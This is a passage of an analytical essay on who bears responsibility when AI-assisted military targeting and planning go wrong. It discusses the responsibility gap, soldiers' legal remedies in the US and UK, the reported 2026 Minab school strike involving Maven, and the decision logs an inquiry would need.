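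*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* reaches a similar conclusion. It makes developers responsible for the system's accuracy and the military organisation responsible for training and guidelines, while commanders remain "ultimately accountable for their actions". That wording leaves a risk that a commander will take all the blame because their name is on the order. Such a commander would be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", an operator who gets the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

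### Does AI leave a gap in responsibility?

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it to some extent. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned as well as on what its makers wrote, so at some point neither the maker nor the operator can predict it. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for the machine's choice, and meaningless to punish the machine. Since a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

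A better example of this gap than the stale count would be a forecast that used current, correct data but was wrong because the model had learned a false pattern, such as one of the accidental rules in Coban's classification trees. Nobody wrote such a rule, and with a large model nobody could have found it by reading the program. With the stale count, people made each of the mistakes.

Even then, the commander chose to rely on a tool that was known to make mistakes. An officer who uses mortar ammunition with a 5% failure rate can't predict which rounds will fail, but is responsible for planning for failures. Marcus Schulzke replies more broadly in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). Armies already divide responsibility among the people who give orders, set limits and carry out the action, and he thinks they can do the same when a machine is part of the chain.

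These replies work well for a forecasting aid, because a human makes the final choice. They weaken as that choice becomes a formality. If an officer has 20 seconds to stop an action that software has already started, it is hard to say the officer chose it. The people who designed that arrangement would then bear more responsibility than the officer.

Many people may die without anyone deserving much blame, for example if ten people were each slightly careless, or if everyone behaved reasonably but was unlucky. The institution can still explain what happened, compensate those harmed and correct the procedure. Under the law of armed conflict, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Criminal guilt is harder to prove because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and someone who honestly relied on an old report may have had neither.

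### When an algorithm chooses the patrol

The duty to verify a target protects civilians, but it does not protect soldiers when their own commander chooses a bad plan or sends the wrong people. If an algorithm selected four soldiers for a patrol and one of them died, that soldier's family would have to rely on national law and might struggle even to find out how the selection was made.

A recent American case gives an idea of what families learn. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US Army Reserve soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. Nobody has suggested that they were there because of an algorithm. In November, the Army briefed at least three of the families. One relative told CBS News that she learned nothing new from a session of about three hours (*Gold Star families frustrated with Pentagon investigation into Iran drone strike*).

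The families also received the Army's report of nearly 400 pages. More than 50 of them were completely blank, according to an Associated Press account in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, although some soldiers described poor protection in sworn statements in the same report. The readable parts recommended no discipline. A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, complained to Congress that commanders had ignored warnings. Senator Richard Blumenthal then demanded all the assessments of the site's protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

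The family of a soldier on the patrol would need even more technical material: the soldier's score, the data behind it, the tool's error rate and the program's objective, such as minimising casualties or spreading risk equally. Some of this would reveal other soldiers' medical details, and the developer might claim the rest as a trade secret. An investigator with access to everything could still tell the family whether the score was accurate and whether it determined who went.

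An American family would have almost no chance of winning damages from the government. In Feres v. United States (1950), the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries to service members that arise from activity "incident to service". A combat patrol falls well within that description. Ending the Feres doctrine wouldn't be enough to allow the claim, because the Act separately excludes claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. The family would receive fixed benefits, including a $100,000 death payment, without having to prove fault.

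It could try to sue the software company instead. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence against claims over a faulty design. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. It is unclear how this would apply to a model that learned its weights from data, because no official specified those weights. If the fault lay in old personnel records, the company would argue that the Army had supplied them. The Army itself would be immune from suit.

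British families have a better chance. Parliament ended a comparable bar on soldiers' claims in 1987, and in Smith v Ministry of Defence (2013) the UK Supreme Court let several claims over deaths in Iraq go ahead. Two of the soldiers died in lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers. Another, Corporal Stephen Allbutt, was killed when one British tank fired on another. The ministry argued that the tank case was covered by combat immunity, which protects the armed forces from negligence claims over what they do in battle. The court refused, by four to three, to extend that immunity to earlier failures in equipment and training. It also held unanimously that the soldiers were within British jurisdiction in Iraq under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life.

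The court did not decide that the ministry had been negligent. It warned judges against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces, and said that claims about high-level political decisions or actions under fire would be hard to bring. The strongest claim over the patrol would therefore concern what happened beforehand, such as the ministry buying a selection tool without testing it. A claim that the lieutenant should have ignored the list that night would be much weaker.

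An otherwise good claim could still fail on causation. English courts usually ask whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the fault. If four of eight soldiers go on each patrol, a fair draw would have given this soldier a 50% chance of staying in camp, which just misses that standard. If only two of the eight had gone, the chance would have been 75%, and the family could meet the standard. A court might find a way to avoid such an odd result, but nobody has brought such a case.

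The family might learn more from an inquest. In England and Wales, a coroner normally investigates a soldier's violent death abroad once the body has come home. The coroner can question witnesses in public but can't decide who is liable.

### The Minab school strike

The 2026 war with Iran has tested how well an inquiry can trace an error through an AI-assisted process. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation and who said that American Tomahawk missiles had hit the school.

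The building stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by about 2017, but the main American intelligence database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The site was entered into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven's output included it among those recommended for the first day.

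The officials also described a hurried process with few checks. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Using Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had once taken hours. The Pentagon had cut US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated information, but the officials didn't know why.

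In the Los Angeles Times account, Palantir's spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence against its software. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The company was therefore able to build such a check, though it may not have been obliged to provide one before the strike.

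AI's role is much less clear than the headlines suggest. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, according to *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a repost of a Military Times article. No public answer settles the question. "Recommended" could mean that a model put the site near the top of a list, or that Maven displayed a choice that people had already made. The New York Times (2026) reported that the language model Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. That report describes Claude's general use and doesn't show that Claude processed this site.

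In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* emphasised human error, while later reports emphasised over-reliance on AI. These explanations are compatible, because if staff trusted software to perform a check that it didn't perform, the mistake was theirs. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is right that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

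According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that didn't show the school. That imagery would date from about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. The officials' image may have been older or less detailed than reported, or somebody may have misread it. The image file, with its date, would show which of these failures occurred.

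In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission's report isn't binding, but prosecutors could later use it as evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

The Pentagon's own report was nearly complete months before the autumn. In October, officials planned to hold it until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar requirement. As of 17 November, Congress had not passed the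 final bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats, who won control of both chambers for the next Congress, have promised closer oversight of the Pentagon.

### Records an inquiry needs

Most of the open questions about Minab concern what the software contained and what people saw on their screens. A system can record both automatically. Records of this kind would also help explain the failed attack on the village.

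| Record | Question about the village | Question about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Was this the version the army had tested, and how did it weigh losses against success? | Which Maven functions and models processed the site? |
| Inputs, with sources and dates | Where did the count of 100 come from, and how old was it? | Which image and database entry did staff use? |
| Forecast or ranking shown | Did the screen show 85% alone, or also a range and a warning? | What did "recommended" mean, and did any warning appear? |
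| Time spent | How long did the staff examine the plan? | How long did each reviewer look at this target? |
| Approval or override, with the reason | Did anyone object or ask for a scout? | Who approved the target, and did anyone question it? |
| Outcome | What happened, and how many soldiers were lost? | What did the missiles hit, and who died? |

Investigators can use the first three records to repeat the calculation. They run the same version of the model on the original inputs and check that it gives 85%. Then they change only the number of defenders to 200. If the forecast drops to 40%, the old count caused the error. If it stays near 85%, the model was also flawed, because doubling the number of defenders hardly changed its forecast. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the system also has to save the text that the officer read.

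The time record is easy to misread. Hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a target. A file can also be open for an hour while its reader does something else. Investigators should compare the recorded time with other signs of work, such as whether the officer opened the image or asked a question.

When a system starts actions itself and a human only monitors it, an attack can go ahead because nobody stopped it. A record of approvals would be empty, so the log would have to include who was on duty, what appeared on the screen, and how long that person had to intervene.

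Neither the developer nor the unit should be able to alter the log after a failure. An army could send a sealed copy each day to an inspector outside the chain of command, who could examine secret material without publishing it. The army should also keep the log for years. Under a 2021 British law, soldiers and families generally have up to six years to sue over overseas operations, so an army that deleted its logs after one year could destroy evidence for a valid claim.

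Detailed logs carry two risks. An enemy who captured them could learn how the army plans, and officers who expect punishment may write their reasons to protect themselves legally. The American armed forces partly address the second problem in aviation. After a crash, they run a safety investigation separate from the legal one, and witnesses can speak to it under a promise that their statements won't be used to discipline them. A similar review of failed forecasts could use the automatic records and leave questions of guilt to another team.

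Records from one disaster can't show whether AI makes attacks more or less dangerous in general. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after (cited in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, so most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes.

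Even that smaller rise may have had nothing to do with AI, because Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If each strike record showed whether software had helped to find, rank or approve the target, investigators could compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, under the same rules of engagement.
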